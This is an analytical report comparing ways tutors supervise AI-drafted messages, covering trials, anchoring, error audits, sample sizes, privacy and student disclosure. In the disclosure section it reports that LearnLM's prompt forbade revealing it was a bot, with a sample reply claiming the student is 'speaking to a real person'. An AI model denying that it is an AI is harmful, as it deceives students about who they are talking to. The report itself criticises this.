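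In August 2026, SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* concluded that published research on AI tutoring lags behind its use in schools. The Tutor CoPilot trial, for example, tested suggestions from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A current model would write better suggestions and could also read the whiteboard, which was not part of GPT-4's input in the trial.

Better suggestions would not help in the 70% of sessions where tutors never pressed the button. If tutors pressed it in 60% of sessions instead of 30%, and the effect in those sessions stayed at 14 points, the overall gain would rise from 4 points to about 8. The increase would probably be smaller, since tutors presumably already ask for help when they need it most.

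## Editing and selecting compared for effort, speed and influence on the tutor

No published trial appears to compare the edit scheme with the select scheme using working tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* compares the LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot trials, but these involved different tutors, age groups and tests, so we can't use their gains of 5.5 and 4 points to rank the schemes.

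The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of writing, which use slightly different terms. *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022) distinguishes guiding a model before it writes, selecting from what it has written, and editing the result. The select scheme counts mostly as guiding, because the tutor chooses a strategy before any text exists, while picking one of Tutor CoPilot's three suggestions counts as selecting.

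### Headlines: steering helped and editing didn't

In *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 40 freelance writers to four groups of ten. Everyone wrote headlines for the same 20 news stories, with or without help from a 2022 OpenAI model. Another 20 freelancers then ranked six headlines for each story, including the published headline and one the model wrote alone.

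| How the headline was written | Average rank (1 is best, 6 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Writer alone | 3.8 |
| Writer picks one of three | 3.7 |
| Writer picks keywords, then one of three | 3.4 |
| Writer picks keywords, then one of three, then edits | 3.4 |
| Model alone | 3.2 |
| Published headline | 3.2 |

Writers who chose keywords before picking a headline ended up with better headlines than those who only picked one. Giving writers the option to edit added time without improving the headlines' ranking, although nine of the ten who had the option used it. The groups didn't differ measurably in their sense of control, but the survey question was only about whether they could influence the final headline, which all of them could.

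These results favour the select scheme, with some caveats. No group edited a draft without steering the model first, so the edit scheme itself was not tested. The statistical tests also treat nearly 400 rankings per group as independent, although they reflect the work of only ten writers.

The writers' steering didn't beat the model working alone either. Similarly, in Bridge, GPT-4's own choices scored as well as the experts'. But a tutor's choices could add more than a writer's keywords did, because a tutor may know things about the child that aren't in the chat, whereas a headline writer works from the same article as the model.

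### Letters: editing was twice as fast

*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite on speed. In the study, 120 people acted as a legislator's staff and answered three letters from constituents. A third wrote unaided, a third could call up five suggested sentences at a time, and a third could generate a full draft and edit it. Other people then rated the replies. The ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from raters who saw no label about AI.

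| How the reply was written | Minutes for three letters | Share of text from the model | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer alone | 16.4 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Writer chooses sentences | 15.8 | 51% | 0.60 |
| Writer edits a full draft | 8.5 | 76% | 0.69 |
| Model's draft, unedited | – | 100% | 0.62 |

Editing a draft took about half as long as writing alone, and the edited replies scored higher than unedited ones. People who chose sentences spent about a quarter of their time choosing, which used up most of the time they saved on typing, but they felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves.

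Text length probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. A headline is finished once someone picks it, so editing can only add time. A 90-word letter takes minutes to type, and a draft saves most of that time. LearnLM's prompt asked for concise messages. The shorter the message, the less typing a draft saves, though it may still save the tutor from thinking of what to say.

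Neither experiment included the hard parts of tutoring. The writers didn't have to work out why someone had made a mistake, and nobody was waiting for their reply.

### Feedback on students' work

Feedback on coursework is closer to tutoring, although it isn't live. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studied a platform that works a little like select-then-edit. The teacher marks a student's short answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The model drafts feedback using that label, and the teacher can edit the draft.

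The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of 1,349 drafts unchanged, close to the 74.4% in the LearnLM trial. So labeling the answer as right or wrong beforehand doesn't obviously lead to more editing. But there was no comparison group, and such a label involves much less than a diagnosis.

About half of the teachers never edited a draft, but many teachers probably saw only a handful. A few very heavy users raised the average to 11.5 drafts per teacher. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts still has a 47% chance of leaving three in a row unedited.

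Two randomised trials with university teaching assistants found no time saving. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave 11 assistants suggested comments on economics essays. The assistants took about as long as they did without suggestions but wrote more comments. Students' revised essays improved more, but the students did no better on a later test.

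*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 course assistants in a machine learning course where written feedback was optional. When the software offered a draft, the share of submissions that received feedback was about 11 percentage points higher, and assistants spent about 10.6 seconds longer per submission at the feedback stage.

Assistants also used the drafts less as the novelty wore off, from 60% of their feedback on the first assignment with drafts to 34% on the last. One said they stopped reading the drafts near the end of term because they just had to finish grading. A tutor in a live chat is always under that kind of time pressure.

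### How a draft could anchor the tutor

Anchoring is the influence that the first answer people see has on their own judgment. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write audio descriptions of videos, describes the risk that anchoring will lead editors to accept flawed text or change it lightly when they should rewrite it.

A draft may change how a tutor diagnoses an error, though no study seems to have measured this. Suppose a student answers 11 to 15 − 6, and the draft suggests counting down from 15. The tutor checks that the method is correct and clear, but may never ask whether the student is taking the smaller digit from the larger. If the student is doing that, counting down will fix this answer without preventing the same error on the next problem.

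There are measurements from other kinds of writing, though most have a second explanation:

- People who edited drafts in the letters experiment wrote 88 words on average, compared with 116 for people who wrote alone. The drafts averaged 74 words. Fu and colleagues suggest anchoring, but the editors may also have decided that a shorter letter was enough.
- Authors in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. The AI abstracts may simply have needed less work. Authors with doctorates did the reverse and changed the AI abstracts more.
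- Editors in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) made about 300 edits per abstract, yet the differences between AI-written and human-written abstracts remained.

The last result is the most convincing because those editors clearly weren't just approving the text without scrutiny. But some of the features that remained after editing were good, such as better structure, so anchoring to a good draft may not harm a novice tutor.

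The share of LearnLM drafts that tutors left unchanged doesn't show how much the drafts influenced them. We would need to know what the tutors would have written without the drafts.

### Thinking before reading

In the select scheme, the tutor gives a cause for the student's error before the model drafts a reply. The tutor has to look at what the student wrote to do this, and can then judge the model's reply against their own idea. Arnold (2025) makes a similar case in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* for writing tools that require a person's input. Arnold accepts that such tools are less efficient and suggests, without measuring it, that they may give writers more control and ownership.

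Mahinpei and colleagues hid each draft until the teaching assistant had graded the work, because instructors and assistants were worried about over-reliance. After reading the drafts, assistants said they would have given a lower grade on 3.9% of submissions. The draft could serve as a second reading only because the assistants had already graded the work independently.

The assistants in the economics course also said they decided for themselves before looking at the AI's judgment, and they overruled it 11.3% of the time. But neither trial required a group to read the AI's version first, so we can't tell how much the order mattered.

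A menu can also influence the tutor. Bridge's categories are coarse, so a tutor who starts from the list may settle for "careless slip" without looking for a more specific explanation. A tutor in a hurry can click the most familiar option without thinking about the student.

A fairly small experiment could measure both effects. Researchers could show tutors student mistakes with known causes, and ask half the tutors to name the cause before reading a draft reply and half to name it afterwards. Some drafts would address the wrong cause. If drafts anchor tutors, those who read the draft first should agree with the wrong drafts more often. Detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 50% to 60% would take about 385 answers per group, if the answers were independent.

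### Sessions per hour

A supervising tutor may be able to help more students at once. Fourteen of the 17 tutors in the LearnLM trial chose this as the model's most useful feature. The trial couldn't measure whether they did help more students, because tutors switched between the two kinds of session within the same hour, so the researchers ran a small simulation afterwards.

Six of the tutors taught while six others played students. A new chat began every minute until the acting tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a student waiting for more than a minute. At that point, tutors working alone had an average of 2.3 chats open, and tutors supervising LearnLM had 3.5. Chats lasted an average of 3.9 minutes when the tutor worked alone and 5.1 minutes when the tutor supervised LearnLM.

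The rate at which a tutor finishes chats is the number of open chats divided by their length. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* then estimates the cost using an average UK online tutoring rate of £35.29 an hour.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per hour | 2.3 × 60 ÷ 3.9 = 35.4 | 3.5 × 60 ÷ 5.1 = 41.2 |
| Tutor's time per session | £35.29 ÷ 35.4 = £0.997 | £35.29 ÷ 41.2 = £0.857 |
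| Model's cost per session | – | £0.004 |
| Total per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Tutors handled 52% more chats at once, but each chat took 31% longer, so they finished only 16% more per hour. The cost per session fell by 13.6%.

This is weak evidence for a staffing plan. If the six supervising tutors had averaged 3.0 chats instead of 3.5, a difference of three chats in total, there would have been no gain. The role-players were also teachers, who may be more patient and easier to understand than a class of 14-year-olds.

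The calculation also combines a peak number of chats with an average session length. Tutors could no longer cope at 2.3 and 3.5 chats, so they couldn't sustain those numbers for an hour. It's unclear where the session lengths come from. They seem to come from the simulation according to the text, but from the main trial according to a table caption. The caption is more plausible, because with a new chat every minute, a tutor would have 2.3 open within about three minutes, before a typical chat had ended. If the caption is right, the lengths come from tutors under a different workload, and a tutor handling 3.5 chats might take longer over each.

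The model's price hardly matters, because almost all of the cost is the tutor's time. The report gives the model's cost as £0.004 per session, although its token counts and prices imply about £0.006. Even if the model cost ten times the reported figure, the saving would be about 10p.

The select scheme has no comparable figures. As a rough guess, suppose a tutor spends 10 seconds choosing a category and strategy, twice per session, and everything else stays as it was with LearnLM. Sessions would last about 5.4 minutes, and the tutor would finish about 39 per hour. If the tutor had to choose before all eight or so messages, that would drop to about 33 per hour, below the rate for a tutor alone. A platform that uses the select scheme should therefore ask the tutor to choose only when the student makes a mistake.

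Wang and colleagues estimated from tutors' usage that Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor per year, roughly what 25 minutes of tutoring costs at the UK rate above. The case for the tool is that it improves replies cheaply, whereas the saving in the Eedi simulation depends on each tutor taking on more students.

### Do tutors learn from the model?

Three of the five tutors interviewed after the LearnLM trial said they had learned from the model's drafts. One used to concentrate on identifying the misconception themselves, and the drafts prompted them to ask students why they had chosen an answer. Another compared the experience to watching another teacher. These comments are encouraging, but nobody tested how the tutors replied without the model before and after the trial.

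Wang and colleagues likewise expect Tutor CoPilot to build tutors' skills. This is part of their theory of how the tool works, but they didn't measure it separately.

The economics course is a closer test, because some assistants had suggestions for the first assignment and none for the second. Several wanted to keep using the AI's approach, such as asking a question that doesn't give away the answer, but couldn't do so regularly. On the second assignment, unaided assistants still gave weaker feedback than those with suggestions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to time pressure. The result shows that having seen good suggestions wasn't enough to replace them, but it doesn't show that anyone got worse.

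*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern among undergraduates who gave each other feedback. AI help improved their feedback, but the improvement shrank when the help ended.

Outside teaching, the evidence is mixed:

- In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people had AI help with arithmetic or reading for 10 to 15 minutes. After losing it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.
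- *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reviews an experiment with 52 software developers learning a new programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others.
- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gains from AI help lasted after researchers removed it, with no sign of harm. It tested this straight after the task.

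Most of these people were doing an unfamiliar task, so they are a better guide to novice tutors than to qualified teachers. For experts, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a worrying result from a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so AI isn't necessarily the cause.

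Editing and selecting might affect tutors' skills differently. A tutor who selects keeps practising diagnosing student errors, while a tutor who edits reads many examples of how to phrase a reply. I would guess that the examples help novices most and that giving up diagnosis harms experienced teachers most, but no study has tested this.

Tutors can also practise outside live sessions, when no child is waiting for a reply. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), trainee tutors write their own reply to a student's error before a model comments on it and suggests a better version, so they have to think first.

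### How large would a decisive trial be?

A trial that compared the schemes directly would need four groups, or arms:

| Arm | What the tutor does when a student makes a mistake |
|---|---|
| Tutor alone | Writes the reply |
| Edit | Revises or approves the model's draft |
| Select | Names the error and picks a strategy, and the model's reply goes out as written |
| Select then edit | Names the error, picks a strategy, then revises or approves the reply |

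Comparing "select" with "select then edit" would show what editing adds, and comparing "edit" with "select then edit" would show what choosing first adds. The three arms with a model should all use the same model and give it the same information about the problem. Tutors in the "select" arm would still need a way to block a false or unsafe message.

To compare two pass rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of sessions needed in each arm is roughly:

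$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Pass rates to tell apart | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|
| 60.7% and 66.2%, as in the LearnLM trial | about 1,200 |
| 62% and 66%, as in the Tutor CoPilot trial | about 2,250 |
| 66% and 68% | about 8,700 |

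The Tutor CoPilot trial had about the right number of sessions for its question, with 2,014 in one arm and 2,122 in the other. The LearnLM trial's next-topic comparison had only 328 and 376 answers, less than a third of the number needed.

The last row matters most for choosing a scheme. If both schemes beat a tutor alone by a few points, the gap between them may well be only two points. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed to detect it.

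Those figures ignore the similarity between sessions with the same tutor, which matters if each tutor stays in one arm. With about five sessions per tutor, as in the Tutor CoPilot trial, and a correlation of 0.05 between a tutor's sessions, each arm would need about 10,500 sessions instead of 8,700, or roughly 2,000 tutors. With 50 sessions per tutor and the same correlation, each arm would need about 30,000 sessions but only 600 tutors. Correcting for multiple comparisons between arms would raise all of these numbers.

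Randomising each session separately, as the LearnLM trial did, would need far fewer tutors. But tutors would then carry habits from one scheme into another, so researchers couldn't measure each scheme's effect on their skills. If tutors stayed in one arm for a term, researchers could ask them all at the end to respond to the same student mistakes without a model.

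## Which errors a supervising tutor stops and which get through

A tutor can stop a bad message only by reading it before the student does. In the edit and combined schemes, the tutor sees the model's text first. In the pure select scheme, the tutor sees a list of choices, and the student gets the reply as the model wrote it.

| Error | Example | Edit scheme | Select scheme | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
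| False mathematics | Saying that 15 − 6 is 11 | Tutor can correct it | No chance to stop it | Tutor can correct it or use another suggestion |
| Misreading the student | Quoting an answer the student never gave | Tutor can correct it after comparing the draft with the chat | Tutor can tell the model the likely cause of the error, but can't fix a misquotation | Same as the edit scheme |
| Giving the answer away | Ending a hint with "15 − 6 = 9" | Tutor can delete it | Tutor can ask for a hint, but the model may still reveal the answer | Tutor can delete it or use another suggestion |
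| Wrong level or pace | Questioning a student who is ready to move on | Tutor can simplify the draft or end the chat | Tutor can choose a simpler approach, but can't change the wording | Tutor can change both the approach and the wording |
| Harmful content | An insult or unsafe advice | Tutor can block it | No chance to stop it | Tutor can ignore the suggestion |

Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 sort factual problems in tutoring replies into three main types: invented details of the student's work, invented details of the task, and incorrect feedback. A tutor can spot bad arithmetic from the draft alone, but needs to see the chat or the question as well to spot an invented detail.

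Some errors are visible only across many messages. Borchers and colleagues cite research that found gender bias in models' feedback on essays. Each comment might look fine to the teacher who approves it, and the bias would appear only when someone compared many comments. Approving messages one at a time is a poor defence against such errors in any of the schemes.

### Choosing a strategy doesn't check the reply

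In the select scheme, the tutor's choices shape the prompt, but nothing compares the finished reply with those choices or with the facts.

GPT-4 followed an expert's choices and still gave away the answer to 15 − 6, and a smaller model got 4 − 3 wrong. Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for a "useful and caring" reply and didn't forbid giving the answer. Adding a rule against it would probably help with a current model, but somebody would still have to read the reply to check that the model had followed the rule.

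There is similar evidence from AI-generated images for mathematics lessons. In *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026), 24 teachers tried tools that gave them control before, during or after the model made an image. When they had control during generation, only 70 of the 117 images (60%) showed the right number of objects. The teachers rated control afterwards as the best way to keep the numbers right, even though it left more of the work to them. The 60% doesn't carry over to tutoring, because image models are worse at counting than language models are at school arithmetic. But the reason for preferring control afterwards also applies to tutoring, since people can only check a number once it exists.

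A platform could keep the select scheme and show the tutor each reply for a few seconds with a button to stop it. This would catch the worst messages without asking the tutor to edit anything.

### The audit of LearnLM's drafts

After the LearnLM trial, supervising tutors reviewed the edits for anything harmful or false. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no harmful drafts and five factual errors in 3,617 drafts (about 0.14%).

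One of the five drafts asked whether the student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2. The tutor changed the 2 to a 3. In another, about an event with a probability of 0.9, LearnLM wrote that the student had chosen "D) Certain". Option D was "Impossible", and the tutor replaced the word.

Of the other three drafts, one asked for three numbers when there were two, one gave the value of an answer option as 0.3 instead of 0.5, and one included the word for "triangle" in Chinese characters. The reviewers labelled the common-factor draft a mathematical error, but it restates the student's answer, so LearnLM may have misquoted the student. If so, none of the five errors was a failed calculation, since four drafts misstated something in the question or the chat and the fifth was accurate apart from the language of one word.

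A tutor who checked only the mathematics could therefore have missed most of these errors. For example, "certain" is a sensible word in a question about probability, and only someone who looked at the answer options would know it was wrong.

According to the paper's methods, the researchers searched for false or harmful text only in the 926 drafts that tutors had edited, which they also sorted by the reason for the edit. They counted the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged but did not review their content, although the results section describes an audit of all 3,617 drafts. Tutors had already corrected all five errors during the trial. The audit would have missed any false statement that a tutor approved.

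The 0.14% rate includes only the errors that tutors caught, so it doesn't measure how often LearnLM's drafts contained errors. Neither does 0.54% (five in 926), because tutors were more likely to edit a draft that contained an error.

The finding of no harmful drafts has the same gap but is easier to believe, because a qualified teacher would be unlikely to approve an insult. Even if the tutors missed no harmful drafts, zero in 3,617 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,200. At that rate, a platform that sends a million messages a year could generate several hundred harmful drafts.

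The researchers also didn't count factual errors in the messages that tutors wrote alone, so there is no human baseline. Experienced teachers make typing mistakes and misread students too, and LearnLM's drafts might have contained more or fewer errors than the tutors' own messages.

### How many errors reached students?

Suppose the tutors caught a share $s$ of LearnLM's errors. Since they caught five,

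$$\text{errors in all} = \frac{5}{s} \qquad \text{errors that reached students} = \frac{5}{s} - 5$$

| Share caught ($s$) | Errors in all | Reached students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 20 |

Even the last row isn't alarming, because 25 errors would be about one in every 145 drafts. With around eight drafts per session, 20 missed errors would have affected at most one session in 23, and some would have been as minor as asking for three numbers instead of two.

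The calculation is rough because five is a small count. The same model and tutors could easily have produced two or nine in another seven weeks. The share caught also varies with the kind of error. Hardly any tutor would overlook Chinese characters in a message to a British teenager, but a plausible wrong number is easy to miss.

### How well do people check a machine's drafts?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a review of research relevant to AI tutors, reports that novices rely on automation too much, that experts rely on it too little, and that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. The review is mainly about learners, but if tutors are similar, the novices who used Tutor CoPilot were at greater risk of automation bias than the qualified teachers who supervised LearnLM.

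Approval rates, such as the 77.8% that Borchers and colleagues found, don't measure this bias, because the same rate could result whether teachers reviewed good drafts carefully or approved bad ones without checking them properly.

The direct test is to plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. No such test with tutors or teachers seems to have been published, but Biro and colleagues ran one with doctors in 2025. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors.

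The physicians missed most of the errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited and that 13 to 15 participants didn't address the errors sufficiently, which implies a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35%. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

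These numbers also imply that, for a typical erroneous draft, about six of the 20 physicians made edits but left the error in. An edit shows that someone read at least part of a message, but they may have been fixing only its tone.

Review works much better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%, when people reviewed notes drafted by speech recognition. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so its errors are probably easier to spot than a fluent but false sentence.

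If tutors in the LearnLM trial caught 25% of errors, 15 would have reached students, compared with about one if they caught 88%. Tutors have some advantages over the physicians, because the drafts they check are one line long and they know school mathematics very well. But they work under time pressure, often with several chats open. Errors were also much rarer in LearnLM's drafts than in the physicians' test, where more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, and it is hard to stay alert for such rare errors.

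Better models will give tutors even less reason to stay alert, but students should still see fewer errors. Suppose a new model cuts the number of errors from 10 to 2 per 3,617 drafts, and less alert tutors catch only 20% of them instead of 50%. The number of errors that reach students would still fall from 5 to 1.6.

Missing content is harder to notice than false content. *For the record* makes this point about clinical notes, where a reviewer has to recognise what isn't there. In tutoring, a draft can be entirely accurate and still ignore the student's misconception, so a tutor who only looks for false statements will approve it.

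A friendly tone may also hide a weak draft. The EU's AI Act expects teachers to oversee high-risk AI in their classes, so *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) tested how 273 trainee teachers judged feedback from an expert, a peer or a language model on a mathematics learning goal. How positive a message sounded was linked to how the trainees rated it, but not to how much of it they used when revising the goal. A tutor with a few seconds to decide may judge a draft mostly by its tone.

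The LearnLM tutors' edits mostly changed the teaching approach rather than the facts. A tutor's edit can also make a draft worse. Borchers and colleagues found that teachers often replaced fuller explanations with short corrections, and warn that teachers may hold mistaken beliefs about learning, such as the myth of learning styles.

### Helping the tutor catch more

The simplest safeguard is to hold each reply until a tutor approves it, as in the LearnLM trial. Without this rule, tutors couldn't have stopped any of the five errors. But the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study also had to send each reply themselves, so requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the text.

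Another safeguard is to put vetted explanations in the prompt, as Eedi did for LearnLM. In the trial paper's example, a student had to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r is −2, and the prompt included the working that leads to 16. The model then only had to discuss a solution that someone else had checked, which may be why none of the five errors was clearly a failed calculation. The trial had no comparison group without the explanations, but earlier studies also found that models did better when given the correct solution.

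Vetted explanations don't stop a model from misquoting the student, and LearnLM may have done so because its prompts left out some answer options. The example prompt gives the option the student first chose but doesn't appear to list the other three. If the platform left them out for other questions too, LearnLM would have lacked the text of "D" when a student switched to it. That could explain both the "Certain" error and the option misquoted as 0.3. Listing all four options would be an easy fix.

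The prompt may also have caused some of the problems with level. For every Year 10 student, it included an instruction to explore complex topics in depth with "nuanced language". If the student was struggling, it would also have included the conflicting instruction to use brief, simple language, and the tutor would have had to fix any unsuitable reply.

Software could check each draft before the tutor sees it. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a proposal for automated review of AI feedback, cites evidence that checking before delivery can reduce false statements. It distinguishes between text that contradicts the source it was based on, text that contradicts itself, and text that contradicts outside facts. Most of LearnLM's known errors seem to have been of the first kind, and software can often detect these by comparing the draft with the question and the chat. Even a simple program that highlighted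 numbers that appear in neither would help the tutor know where to look. But it would also flag some correct drafts, and if it did so often, tutors would learn to ignore it.

Platforms should also check a random sample of the drafts that tutors approve. The LearnLM team could still do this with its records. If reviewers read 375 of the 2,691 unchanged drafts and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the full set contained fewer than 20. Reading all of them would take about 22 hours at half a minute each, which is not much time for a trial that makes claims about safety.

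The platform could choose some of the sample by how likely each draft was to need editing. Borchers and colleagues trained software to predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would revise it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, their best version ranked the edited one higher about 75% of the time, with an uncertainty range from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 77%. Drafts that the software predicted a tutor would change but that were sent unedited would be worth a second look.

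A platform could measure the catch rate by occasionally showing tutors a draft with a deliberate error, and blocking the draft from reaching the student if the tutor approves it. Tutors should agree to this beforehand. A hundred such drafts would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The deliberate errors would also give tutors a reason to keep reading carefully, because errors would no longer be so rare.

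Finally, a platform can limit the number of chats each tutor has open. In the small simulation after the LearnLM trial, supervising tutors could no longer keep up at an average of 3.5 simultaneous chats. With sessions of 5.1 minutes and about eight turns, a tutor with that many chats gets a new draft to approve about every 11 seconds, compared with every 19 seconds for two chats. The simulation didn't measure missed errors, and tutors may start to miss them well before they fall behind. Until someone measures this, a limit of two or three chats would be a cautious start.

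### Privacy

To get a draft, the platform must send information about the student to a model, often one that another company runs. For Tutor CoPilot, Wang and colleagues limited this by removing names and sending only the last ten messages. Sessions in the trial averaged about 85 messages, so each request shared a small part of the session. A tutor who made several requests would have shared more, since each one sent the latest ten messages.

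This protection had a drawback, because tutors in the pilot studies preferred the results with more context when the researchers varied the limit between five and ten messages. A model that isn't given the start of a conversation may repeat a hint the student has already tried, or misread a short answer such as "3?". The tutor can see the whole chat and correct these mistakes, but doing so takes more time.

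Wang and colleagues note that even after names are removed from a chat, students and tutors can still reveal who they are through an email address, a phone number or a personal story. Sending the model the whiteboard or the student's voice would help it understand the problem but could reveal more.

In the LearnLM trial, the model received the student's first name and the full conversation. A first name makes a message friendlier, but the model could write a placeholder for the platform to fill in afterwards.

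### Telling students about the model

LearnLM's prompt prohibited it from revealing that it was a bot and from using the words "bot" and "AI". One of the sample replies for rude students was "please remember you are speaking to a real person!"

The sample reply was partly true, since students knew that their tutors might use AI and a qualified teacher was approving every message. In a chat without a supervising tutor, the same reply would be a lie. Even with one, a student who sincerely asks whether a person wrote the message should get an honest answer, which only the tutor can ensure.

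Platforms may worry that students will value help less if they know it came from AI. Borchers and colleagues cite a large study in which students rated feedback as less credible once they knew AI had written it. The trainee teachers in *AI, Expert or Peer?* also rated the model's feedback more highly when they believed a person had written it. They correctly identified the model's messages only 36% of the time, hardly better than guessing among three sources. But their beliefs about who wrote the feedback didn't affect how much of it they used.

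In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, whether the tutor was supposedly an AI or a human made little difference to how helpful or reliable students found the feedback, but it did affect their wider experience of the tutoring. Students also explained the two kinds of tutors' errors differently. One participant blamed an AI tutor's grading mistake on its memory, while another saw a human tutor's mistake as ordinary human error.

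Not telling students whether their tutor is human also has a drawback, because they may spend the session wondering. In early analysis for Bridge, Wang and colleagues found that poor learning outcomes were strongly associated with students being distracted by this question. The distraction may not have caused the poor outcomes, since a student who is already lost has more reason to ask about the tutor. Still, telling students clearly at the start might save some of that time.

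For the edit and combined schemes, the statement could be short: "Your tutor sometimes uses AI to help write messages, and reads every message before sending it." The second half would be false in the pure select scheme, so the platform would have to tell students that AI writes some messages and that nobody checks them first.

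## Whether schools need a tutor between the model and the student

A platform that promises students that a tutor will read every message has to pay for the tutor's time. That expense was easy to justify when GPT-4 accepted 11 as the answer to 15 − 6. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so the case for a supervising tutor now depends more on tutors' other work, such as noticing that a child is bored or getting a silent child to answer. The cheaper alternative is direct use, in which the model replies to the student without anyone reading the message first.

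### The comparison that both trials left out

A school deciding whether to pay for supervision needs to know what a tutor adds to a model. The LearnLM and Tutor CoPilot trials did not test this, because neither gave any students a model without a tutor. Their results show only the effect of giving tutors a model.

The SCALE Initiative nevertheless took the LearnLM trial as a sign that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". A reader of Eedi's newsletter objected that someone still needed to assess the harm an unmoderated model might do. Eedi's second trial won't settle the disagreement, because a tutor reviews every message in that trial too.

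The tutors' approval rate doesn't show whether schools need them either. They sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged, but a session had about eight drafts, so they changed an average of two per session. If those changes had been spread randomly across drafts, about 91% of sessions would have had at least one. The true share is probably lower, because the larger edits tended to come at the end of conversations.

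A trial of direct use would mainly need to show that students lose little without the tutor. If supervision makes no real difference, the number of sessions needed in each group to rule out a loss larger than $d$ is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate, and the two constants correspond to a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With a pass rate of 66%, ruling out a loss of more than 5 percentage points takes about 1,100 sessions per group, and ruling out one of more than 2 points takes about 6,900. A large platform could collect that many in a few weeks.

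### Students who never ask for help

The best evidence on direct use in American schools comes from a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the non-profit Khan Academy's practice website. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes the trial, in which randomly assigned students at 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The schools' version of Khanmigo had instructions to coach students instead of giving them answers.

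Being assigned to the programme raised students' mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A full year of active participation raised scores by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 56th. The ratio of those effects suggests that assigned students averaged roughly half that much participation.

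These gains resemble those Khan Academy produces without an AI tutor, and how students used Khanmigo may explain why. Although 96% of them tried it at least once, *One Click Away* reports that the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

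For a typical student, about five out of six sessions with a mistake contained no conversation, so a tutor waiting to approve Khanmigo's replies would have had nothing to read in those sessions. In the LearnLM trial, a wrong first answer alerted a tutor, who opened a chat without waiting for the student to ask. Some of the benefit in that trial may have come from this rule, which a platform could copy without hiring anyone. It is unclear whether a 12-year-old would answer a chatbot that starts the conversation.

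The Tennessee trial can't isolate what Khanmigo contributed, because the students who had it also had Khan Academy's exercises. Khan Academy emphasizes the 0.14 figure and notes that the students began below grade level and that the comparison students used other educational software, so the gain is on top of whatever that software did for them. Those are fair points, but 0.14 is an estimate for students who took part fully, and a school that buys the product will get the average student's result.

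### Adults who get students to take part

Low use is a problem for AI tutors in other subjects too. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026) describes two children in New Mexico who tried Amira, an AI reading tutor. The boy looked at the screen and refused to start. His sister used it and stumbled over "usually". Amira had her repeat the word and spend time on its definition, but her mother said the girl already knew what it meant and just hadn't decoded the letters.

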